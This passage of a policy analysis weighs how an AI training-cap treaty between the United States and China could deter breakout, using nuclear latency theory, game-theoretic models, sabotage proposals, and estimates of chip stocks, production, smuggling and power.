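Destroying both sides' data centers under MACD would restore the United States' tenfold advantage in chips, though China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. This gives China another reason not to carry out its threat, but it could also tempt an American president to carry out the American one if China seemed to be catching up. That temptation would be weak while the economy depended on the data centers, but a treaty meant to remove the advantage of breaking out should not reward either side if the treaty collapses.

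The same numbers affect whether either state would sign. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Some critics in Mowshowitz's survey share Friedman's doubt that any terms would suit both governments. Mowshowitz agrees that such terms will be hard to find, but points out that many deals looked impossible until the benefits became large enough.

### Holding back chips instead

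Davidson would instead start by having governments ban new computing capacity and new chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Much less computing capacity would then build up, so if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would be slower.

Davidson admits that this has serious drawbacks. Companies short of compute would turn sooner to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read, whereas companies with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read and check. Better algorithms would also leak to covert projects. Davidson would limit these leaks by tightening security and favoring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on chips that covert projects don't have.

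Davidson's main argument is that governments could change course more easily under his proposal. If improving algorithms turned out to be too dangerous, they could permit more data centers, although building them would take time. If they started with Plan A and found that MACD did not work, they would have to persuade people to give up hugely valuable data centers and factories. Plan A also appeals to reversibility but reaches the opposite conclusion, because governments can destroy a data center but cannot make the world forget an algorithm. Plan A is right about what is physically possible, but Davidson has the better political argument, since a government that would not destroy its data centers to punish a cheat probably would not do so as a precaution either.

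One reader replied to Davidson at Forethought that his alternative was meaningfully worse, because progress in algorithms is less predictable and someone might discover a new kind of AI that learned continually and from much less data. The two governments would also have to agree on which research was safe, and the reader could not see how they would. Plan A has the same difficulty, because its consortium would also judge algorithms, but the plan would rely less on those judgments.

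The size of covert projects should affect the choice. If inspectors could find nearly all the chips, leaving too few hidden to be dangerous even with the best algorithms, leaks would matter less and Davidson's approach would look better. If a rival had hidden enough chips to train a dangerous model once algorithms improved, Plan A's limits on algorithms would be worth more. Governments would have to choose before inspectors had finished looking.

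Both sides think the deal could well collapse. Plan A treats this as a reason to solve alignment within about a decade, while Davidson sees it as a reason not to accumulate so much compute in the meantime. If every failure covered by Plan A's 48% estimate led to a race, and MACD worked half the time, about a quarter of worlds that adopted the plan would end up in the very fast race Davidson fears. He still leans only slightly toward his own alternative, and suspects that Plan A's authors are not sure either.

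## The case that mutual readiness to break out deters cheating

MIRI's draft and Plan A both rely on inspectors to catch breakout and governments to punish it. An older argument, developed for nuclear weapons, relies on the rival's ability to break out to deter cheating. If both sides can restart quickly, a state that cheats can expect its rival to follow within weeks, so it gains little by cheating. A treaty based on this argument would deliberately leave both sides some latent capacity.

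### Schelling on deterrence after disarmament

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmed countries would still have to deter each other from rearming, because nothing short of "universal brain surgery" could make people forget how to build weapons. Many people had assumed that total disarmament would make deterrence unnecessary. Schelling made the argument in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article, and developed it further in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

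In September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it later used in the Second World War, which delayed but did not prevent its part in the war. Schelling argued that in a disarmed world a country would be safe only if it could mobilize faster than an enemy could prepare to overcome it, and if the enemy knew this.

A difference in speed could therefore be decisive. The first country to rebuild a few nuclear weapons could use them on its rival's weapons plants, so winning the race to rearm would win it the war. If its lead were obvious, it could issue an ultimatum instead of fighting. Schelling thought that even a small lead might be enough, and that burying or scattering the plants might not save the slower side.

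The advantage of going first depends on the type of military force. The Israeli army of the 1960s consisted largely of reservists, whom the country could not keep mobilized for long, so in a crisis its leaders might have to choose between striking early and waiting while an enemy assembled. A Polaris missile on a submarine was hard to destroy, so its owner could wait. Mutual readiness makes a treaty more stable only if restarting is more like the Polaris case, where going first gains little.

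Under a training cap, whether this condition holds depends on how evenly the two sides' capacity is matched. In the earlier example with a 30-day conversion delay, State A needs 44 days to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and State B needs 175. Suppose each would notice the other's breakout after 14 days and restart at once. If B cheats, A still finishes on day 58, almost four months before B, so B has no reason to try. If A cheats, B finishes on day 189, nearly five months after A, so B's readiness does not deter A. If both had A's capacity, the cheater would finish only two weeks ahead.

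### Weaponless deterrence and virtual arsenals

The American writer Jonathan Schell turned this analysis into a proposal in *The Abolition* (1984). The nuclear powers would destroy their weapons but keep an agreed degree of readiness to rebuild them. If one began to rearm, the others would too, and the cheating country would soon be back in the nuclear standoff it had left. Schell wanted no world police force. He expected countries to comply because each knew that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage". A critical review in The New York Review of Books quoted this passage and objected that it amounted to telling the superpowers to agree to agree. The complaint is fair, because the passage gives the condition a treaty has to create but not a way to create it.

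Ford (2010) calls the idea "countervailing reconstitution" and traces it to the start of the nuclear age. It returned in a more modest form after the Cold War, when Mazarr (1995) proposed in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* that countries ban assembled, usable weapons but keep the parts and skills to reassemble them. *Nuclear weapons in a transformed world*, a later essay collection on the proposal, included Russian, French and Japanese views and a chapter on managing differences in how quickly countries could reconstitute their weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a structural realist who contributed to the collection, was among the critics who thought such arsenals would be unstable in a crisis.

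Yet the idea fits Waltz's picture of world politics rather well. Acton (2016) notes in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* that it appeals to realist arguments about self-help. Each state enforces the treaty itself, without needing a court or ally. Schell points out in *The Power of Abolition* that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, the United States could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. The same would probably be true of a training cap. Sanctions might restrain a small country, but China and the United States would each have more to fear from the other's chips than from sanctions.

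A threat to restart training is also easier to believe than threats of many other punishments, because a state that restarts keeps its chips and gains a model. Under mutually assured compute destruction, by contrast, the enforcer may lose its own data centers. The restarting state must still finish training soon enough to matter, which depends on how quickly it detects the other side's breakout.

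### The race to rearm

Schelling himself came to think a world of latent nuclear powers would be more dangerous than one with modest arsenals. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) returned to the subject after Henry Kissinger, George Shultz and two other senior American statesmen had revived interest in abolition. He wrote that Switzerland does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Similarly, the question of whether a country has the bomb is best answered with a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but India, having already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

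Governments would have good reason to shorten that schedule. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a freezer, and Schelling expected any responsible government to have some available in a crisis and to assume that others did too. Once war looked likely, all of them would rush to rearm. The first to succeed could bomb its rivals' facilities or demand access to dismantle them. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that the urge to strike first would dominate.

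Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling relied too heavily on the idea that a country with a handful of nuclear weapons could rule the world as long as nobody else had any. A country with three untested bombs might not dare to attack a large rival that could rebuild its own within weeks. If so, the urge to strike first would be weaker than Schelling feared. This reply is stronger for a single AI training run than for bombs, since nobody knows whether the first model to finish would give its owner any way to stop a rival from finishing the second.

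Defenders of latent deterrence can also propose that countries spread out and protect their means of rearming, as the United States spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. A treaty could keep countries' lead times for rearming equal. Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that rivals in a crisis might sign a quick "rearmament agreement". Each would build a minimum deterrent under the inspections already in place, and none would have to fear losing a race to rearm.

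AI data centers are harder to spread out and protect, because a large training run needs its chips close together. A treaty that gathers chips at a few monitored sites, as MIRI's does, makes them more vulnerable. Schelling objected similarly to plans to remove nuclear warheads from their missiles and store them centrally, because an enemy could then disable the force by hitting the warheads, the missiles or the roads between them. A state that relied on restarting training would have the same worry about its chips, power stations and network links.

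Schelling thought a president who ordered a slow, well-protected retaliatory force would alarm other countries less than one who ordered a crash program of bombs and long-range aircraft. A training run has no obviously defensive version, so a state that restarts training only to keep up looks much like one that is racing to win. A false alarm could therefore lead both sides to restart.

### What nuclear latency has done for its owners

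No two nuclear powers have disarmed and then relied on each other's ability to rearm, so most of the evidence comes from countries that could build a bomb but have not. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. In a preliminary analysis, countries with such plants were less likely to be targets in military disputes. This could partly reflect other advantages, since these countries are often rich or have powerful allies.

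Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) drew on statistics and case studies and found that nuclear latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence, but also provokes conflict and arms races.

An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities if they had already fought that country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. From Washington's point of view, China meets all three conditions, and the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, even though Iran was close to having material for a bomb. Japan has had similar technical capacity for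 decades without being attacked, so the relationship between the countries seems to matter at least as much as the capacity.

In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe, who co-wrote *Dual Use Deception*, studied when a country can win concessions by threatening to build a bomb. He found that more capacity to build one adds leverage only up to a point. A country needs enough to make the threat believable, but with too much it can no longer convincingly promise to hold back. The same trade-off would apply under a training cap. A state two weeks from a forbidden run can easily threaten to restart, but its rival may doubt that it will hold off until it has a reason.

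India and Pakistan in 1990 are a closer example of mutual latency. Neither had declared a nuclear arsenal, but each probably believed the other could assemble weapons quickly. A crisis over Kashmir that year ended without war, which some scholars attribute to latent deterrence. Even if it helped then, the two countries did not remain latent. Both openly tested weapons in 1998, and they fought again, at Kargil, the following year.

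### The agreement that rewards the first defector least

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security processor attached to an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block computations that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie ask what kind of agreement using such chips would be most likely to last.

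They model two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If either defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and they race. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it is worth nothing. With probability p, the race ends in a catastrophe that also leaves both with nothing. If q is the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, neither state gains by defecting as long as:

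W × (1 − p) × q < 1

In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement then holds if q, the first defector's chance of winning, is below 74%. Quick detection would keep q near 50% for evenly matched states, because the other side would restart almost at once. Other things being equal, the most stable agreement is therefore the one in which defecting first raises a state's chance of winning the least.

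The result depends heavily on how much states value winning (W). If W is 2, the limit on q falls to 56%, and the risk of catastrophe (p) has to rise to about a third to bring it back to 75%. Aarne and Petrie also say that no value of q would make defection worthwhile once p exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. This changes the threshold from two-thirds to one-third when W is 1.5, and from one-third to two-thirds when W is 3.

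They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to count losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, and that correcting this could make defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

The same formula covers unequal chip stocks. Suppose State A has so many more chips than B that it would win 80% of the races it started. In the main example, defecting would then be worth 1.08 to A and keeping the agreement 1, so A would defect. A would keep the agreement if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. B could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more to A, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a way to persuade a reluctant leader to sign. B would then be making concessions because A could break out faster, which is close to what Beijing fears from an equal quota.

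Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using flexHEGs. In a verification agreement, the chips only report what they are doing, so a state can break the rules whenever it likes. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Under verification, the rival could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, as long as detection was fast.

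The drawback is that both sides would keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement failed, the race could be extremely fast. Tom Davidson raises much the same objection to Plan A. In the model, this danger helps deter cheating, because a higher risk of catastrophe makes defection less attractive. Schelling made a similar point about military forces, noting that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes quarrelsome passengers more careful. He still thought too little stability was the more likely problem. The danger also deters only governments that recognize it, and a government that thinks it can control superintelligence may put p close to zero.

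Aarne and Petrie prefer verification, with one exception. Locked chips would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, because its rival could not restart in time. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible. It would become more plausible if the legal stock of chips grew at the rate set out in Plan A.

### Sabotage in place of a restart

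In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different threat. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sought AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might secretly degrade the training run, hack the data center or, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and no great power would let a rival gain the means to overwhelm it.

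The threat of sabotage could deter a state from cheating even if the threat of a rival resuming its own training would not. State B cannot match State A's training run in time, but it may be able to sabotage that run. This would take hackers or missiles more than chips, so having equal chip stocks would matter much less.

MAIM also works best when chips are exposed to sabotage, whereas a state that relies on restarting wants its chips dispersed and protected. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build data centers far from cities, make the activity in them more visible to rivals, and agree on a clear ladder of escalation. A treaty could not fully protect both sides' ability to restart while leaving their chips open to sabotage.

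The proposal drew a good deal of criticism, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered several critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems did AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Wildeford and Delaney also argued that MAIM lacked the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not need retaliation, because it works by stopping a project before it finishes, and that the threat can deter even if nobody knows who carried out the attack.

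Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more difficult problem. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it has little reason not to try. David Abecassis argued similarly that if a project costs 1 and success is worth 20, a state should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would still push a determined state toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. These effects would be useful, but less so than preventing the attempt. Bombing would deter more than hacking a single training run, because the state would also lose chips that earn money from customers.

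Rehman and colleagues also feared that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and Jason Ross Arnold pointed to sudden advances that outsiders might not see coming. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed, but said any race to superintelligence would carry these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that openly discussing limits and inspections would reduce them. They may be right about an uncontrolled race, but if both states were complying with a working treaty, a mistaken act of sabotage could start the breakout it was meant to prevent.

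Critics disagreed most sharply over when a state should act. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put the time to superintelligence at months to years, and that better inspections would allow earlier red lines if necessary. But growth in computing power on the scale of Plan A would sharply cut that time, so their reply is more convincing if states limit the growth of their chip stocks.

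A training cap would give MAIM a much clearer red line. Automated research can begin gradually inside ordinary company work, but a training run either exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP or does not. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful, and point out that the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Even so, an agreed number would make an attack on a complying data center harder to excuse, and a government planning to cheat would know roughly when to expect an attack.

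## How much compute each side holds and could add

A threat to restart training deters best when the two sides are evenly matched, and the United States and China are not close to that. Neither government publishes a count of its AI chips, so researchers estimate the totals from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and court documents. They put the American lead at between six to one and fourteen to one, depending mostly on which chips they assign to which country.

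### Who owns the chips, where they are and who rents them

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides them among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and the research group's own study of large data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%, and Google alone had about 5 million H100e. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

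The gap between the United States and China is smaller when chips are counted by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

American companies also own many chips in other countries. Cloud providers based in the United States have about 80% of the world's AI compute, according to King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). If only 72% is on American soil, roughly 8% is American-owned but located abroad, almost as much as China has at home. Washington would need the host governments' cooperation to use those chips in a breakout. China has no equivalent reserve. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) found no evidence of any large AI data center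 outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

Chinese companies instead rent chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan. Such rentals were legal when Carnegie wrote in May.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count all of China's compute, including rented chips. Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Chinese chipmakers also publish figures, but how well their chips perform is less clear. For smuggled and rented chips, Zakaria ran simulations that drew thousands of random values from plausible ranges.

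| Where the chips came from | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these H100e were in China. A reader pointed Zakaria to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second each) at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it is about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million figure. But official Chinese figures do not always use the same numerical precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites a national target for 2025 of 300,000 petaFLOPS in 32-bit operations.

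In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from how much its AI services need. He calculated that inference needs 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve customers are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so meeting that need takes about 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between runs, which brought his estimate of the total bought to 2.8 million.

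The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 20% is a guess based on conversations. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. If 20% is about right, a Chinese breakout could begin partly on idle chips, without taking many away from customers.

The ratio between the two countries at the end of 2025 then looks like this:

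| Chips counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, without smuggled chips | 14 million (five largest companies) | 1 million | 14 to 1 |
| Owned, with smuggled chips | 14 million (five largest companies) | 1.7 million | 8 to 1 |
| On national soil (October 2026 shares) | 72% of the world's | 10% of the world's | 7 to 1 |
| Available for use, including rented chips | up to 17 million | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |

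The last row could be badly wrong. King could only narrow the amount of American cloud compute that Chinese companies might be renting to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the maximum possible after subtracting the compute that American labs rent. If it were true, Chinese companies would have access to more than half the world's AI compute.

Even so, rented chips should count for little in an estimate of breakout time, because the owner or the host government can cut off access on the day China leaves a treaty. A secret breakout could use them until somebody noticed. Carnegie's examples suggest that distance is not a serious obstacle. Zakaria doubted that rented chips could support large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far, but the chips in a run mostly exchange data with each other. Washington tightened its rental rules in November 2026, which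 should reduce the number of chips China rents, though Chinese companies may find other ways to rent.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures compute in gigawatts, and puts China's share at about 11%. Part of the increase over its share in H100e comes from China's older, less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work. Part may come from smuggled chips, which Epoch added to the data on April 30. Counting in H100e also undervalues some chips for inference. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 15% of an H100. That figure is about right for training, but the H20's fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

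None of these databases is very precise. In April, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, as much computing power as it credited to all Chinese companies. Older figures come from narrower samples. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States 75% and China 15% of the computing power in a database of large clusters. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch's data on clusters, say the Chinese numbers should be read as lower bounds because they include only systems that outsiders have verified.

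### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The gap in production is wider than the gap in stocks. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e, or 26 times as much computing power. Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's output at the end of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei. McGuire's forecast a year earlier was similar, at under 3% in the main case and about 4% if Huawei produced twice as many chips.

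These comparisons leave out other companies on both sides. Smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, accounted for a little over a fifth of Zakaria's count of Chinese-made compute. Google's own chips add more to the American side. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts their shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

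Huawei has two problems. Its chips are weak, because American and allied export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. It also lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch thinks memory is the tighter limit for now, as the sources for Huawei's 2026 production suggest:

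| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary, slower memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects this reserve to run out in 2026. Huawei would then have to rely on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT. CXMT started about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts 100,000 a month by 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make only about a million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than Nvidia makes now.

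Imports could add to China's compute much faster than its factories can. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these sales would add about 3 million H100e, more than three times Huawei's output this year. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China, depending on which of two measures is used for Nvidia's chips. Large sales of older Nvidia chips would greatly reduce that lead. By Bessent's account in November, China had ordered few H200s, so most of these sales have not happened. Any chips sold would stay in China even if the United States later stopped the sales.

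*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2 by the China research firm Rhodium Group, also projects a large effect from American policy. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets those firms rent compute through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at seven to one in 2027 and falls to between three and five to one by 2030. If Washington cracks down on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the ratio is twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it rises to seventeen to one if China is slow to expand its own chip production, or falls to five to one if China expands it quickly.

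The three-to-one result overstates how close China would be to breakout, because it includes compute that American companies could switch off. A five-to-one ratio after a strict crackdown would worry Washington more, because China would own and control most of the chips counted on its side.

### Output after a breakout

China's factories could make more AI chips in an emergency than they do now, because SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, also uses its most advanced production lines for phone processors and other products. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000 a month. If all the capacity went to Ascend, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a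 year.

Each Ascend 950 contains two computing dies and counts as about half an H100. Twenty million dies a year would therefore give 10 million chips, or roughly 5 million H100e, almost six times what Huawei makes now.

The limited supply of HBM would prevent most of this if every chip needed it, but Huawei has already designed one that doesn't, the 950PR. It uses slower memory and suits work that involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data, such as processing long passages of text in training. A government in a hurry might therefore accept large numbers of such chips, though they would be much worse at the part of training in which a model generates its own attempts at a task. Using them on this scale would also take ordinary memory away from phones and computers, and the first extra chips would take about half a year to arrive.

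TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, also produced nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of export controls. McGuire thinks many or even all of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B and 910C chips may have come from TSMC. If so, Chinese factories produced fewer chips than past Ascend sales suggest.

American output could fall after a breakout, because the United States designs the best chips but relies on Taiwan to make them. TSMC has a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production and packaging is in Taiwan, and much of the fast memory comes from South Korea. The United States can get the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is adding this year only while ships and aircraft can leave Taiwan and the Taiwanese government is willing to sell. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop most new American AI chips without disrupting production at SMIC. TSMC also couldn't easily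 make more chips for an American breakout. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply chain as AI companies compete for processors, memory and packaging.

A war over Taiwan would hurt the Chinese economy too. Epoch AI's *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, from October, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in chip supply. But that estimate covers the whole economy, from cars to appliances, so it is little help in judging which side could still train AI models.

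China also has some leverage over American chip factories. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that over 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy originate in China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths used to make chips. If China cut off these supplies, it would probably take months to reduce output, since factories keep stocks of materials. That might be too slow to affect a short training run.

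### Power and space for new chips

New chips add to a breakout only when they have a building, cooling and electricity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, the size of its cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100e and 351 megawatts by early 2028. Adding those 60,000 H100e would take more than a year and cost about $7 billion.

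Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. China therefore needs roughly twice as much electricity for the same training. It can probably supply that much, since McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts, which is a lot to connect in a year but little for China's grid.

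In the United States, power may run short before chips do. At OpenAI's average power use per unit of compute in 2025, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 25 gigawatts. Actual US demand is lower because newer chips do more computing per watt and some of Nvidia's chips go abroad. But data centers have become unpopular with voters, so new chips may have to wait for a grid connection.

Replacing old chips at sites that already have power would be quicker. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance of the previous generation per megawatt. If that held in practice, a site that swapped one generation for the next could increase its computing power fivefold without a new power line, though it might need different racks and cooling. The United States would gain more from this than China, which can't legally buy the newest chips. A half-empty data center with a working grid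 connection could also add chips quickly, so its chip count understates its value in a breakout. Inspectors would need to record unused megawatts as well as chips.

### Smuggled chips and deliberately hidden ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed estimate of how many chips smugglers have taken to China. It gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote the report, estimated the number at both points.

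Juniewicz collected indictments and press investigations that together describe nearly 300,000 H100e as diverted or missing. Most of these come from two cases. Employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, cannot account for about 111,000. Juniewicz discounted these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, Juniewicz guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

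At the other end, Juniewicz multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Juniewicz assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an adjustment for buyers who avoid dealers, the estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The final estimate averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the first. As Juniewicz notes, this narrows the range without making either model more accurate, so the range looks somewhat more certain than it should. It still extends from a modest side channel to one that supplied most of China's AI compute. Other studies agree fairly well, including Zakaria's median of 452,000, but they are not independent checks, because Zakaria and Juniewicz both built on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security.

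Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). On December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported in SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China (*No Red Flags*). At OpenAI's average power per H100e, that is about 1.3 million H100e, near the top of Epoch's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of another year.

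Nanos and colleagues also found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. They infer that much of it is AI hardware because prices were around $400,000 a unit, far above those of ordinary servers. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e. Smugglers may therefore have moved about as much in 2026 as in all previous years combined. But the 620,000 figure is very rough, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

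Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and many are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that Beijing could declare to a treaty's inspectors. The compute available to a covert project would depend on how many chips China could keep off the declared list, rather than on how many were smuggled.

Plan A estimates with 80% confidence that China could have diverted between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the deal begins without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the American government carries out the plan's tracking policies competently. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e out of some 200 million in early 2029, or 0.25%. Plan A says that its team had different intuitions about the estimate and that it remains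 quite uncertain.

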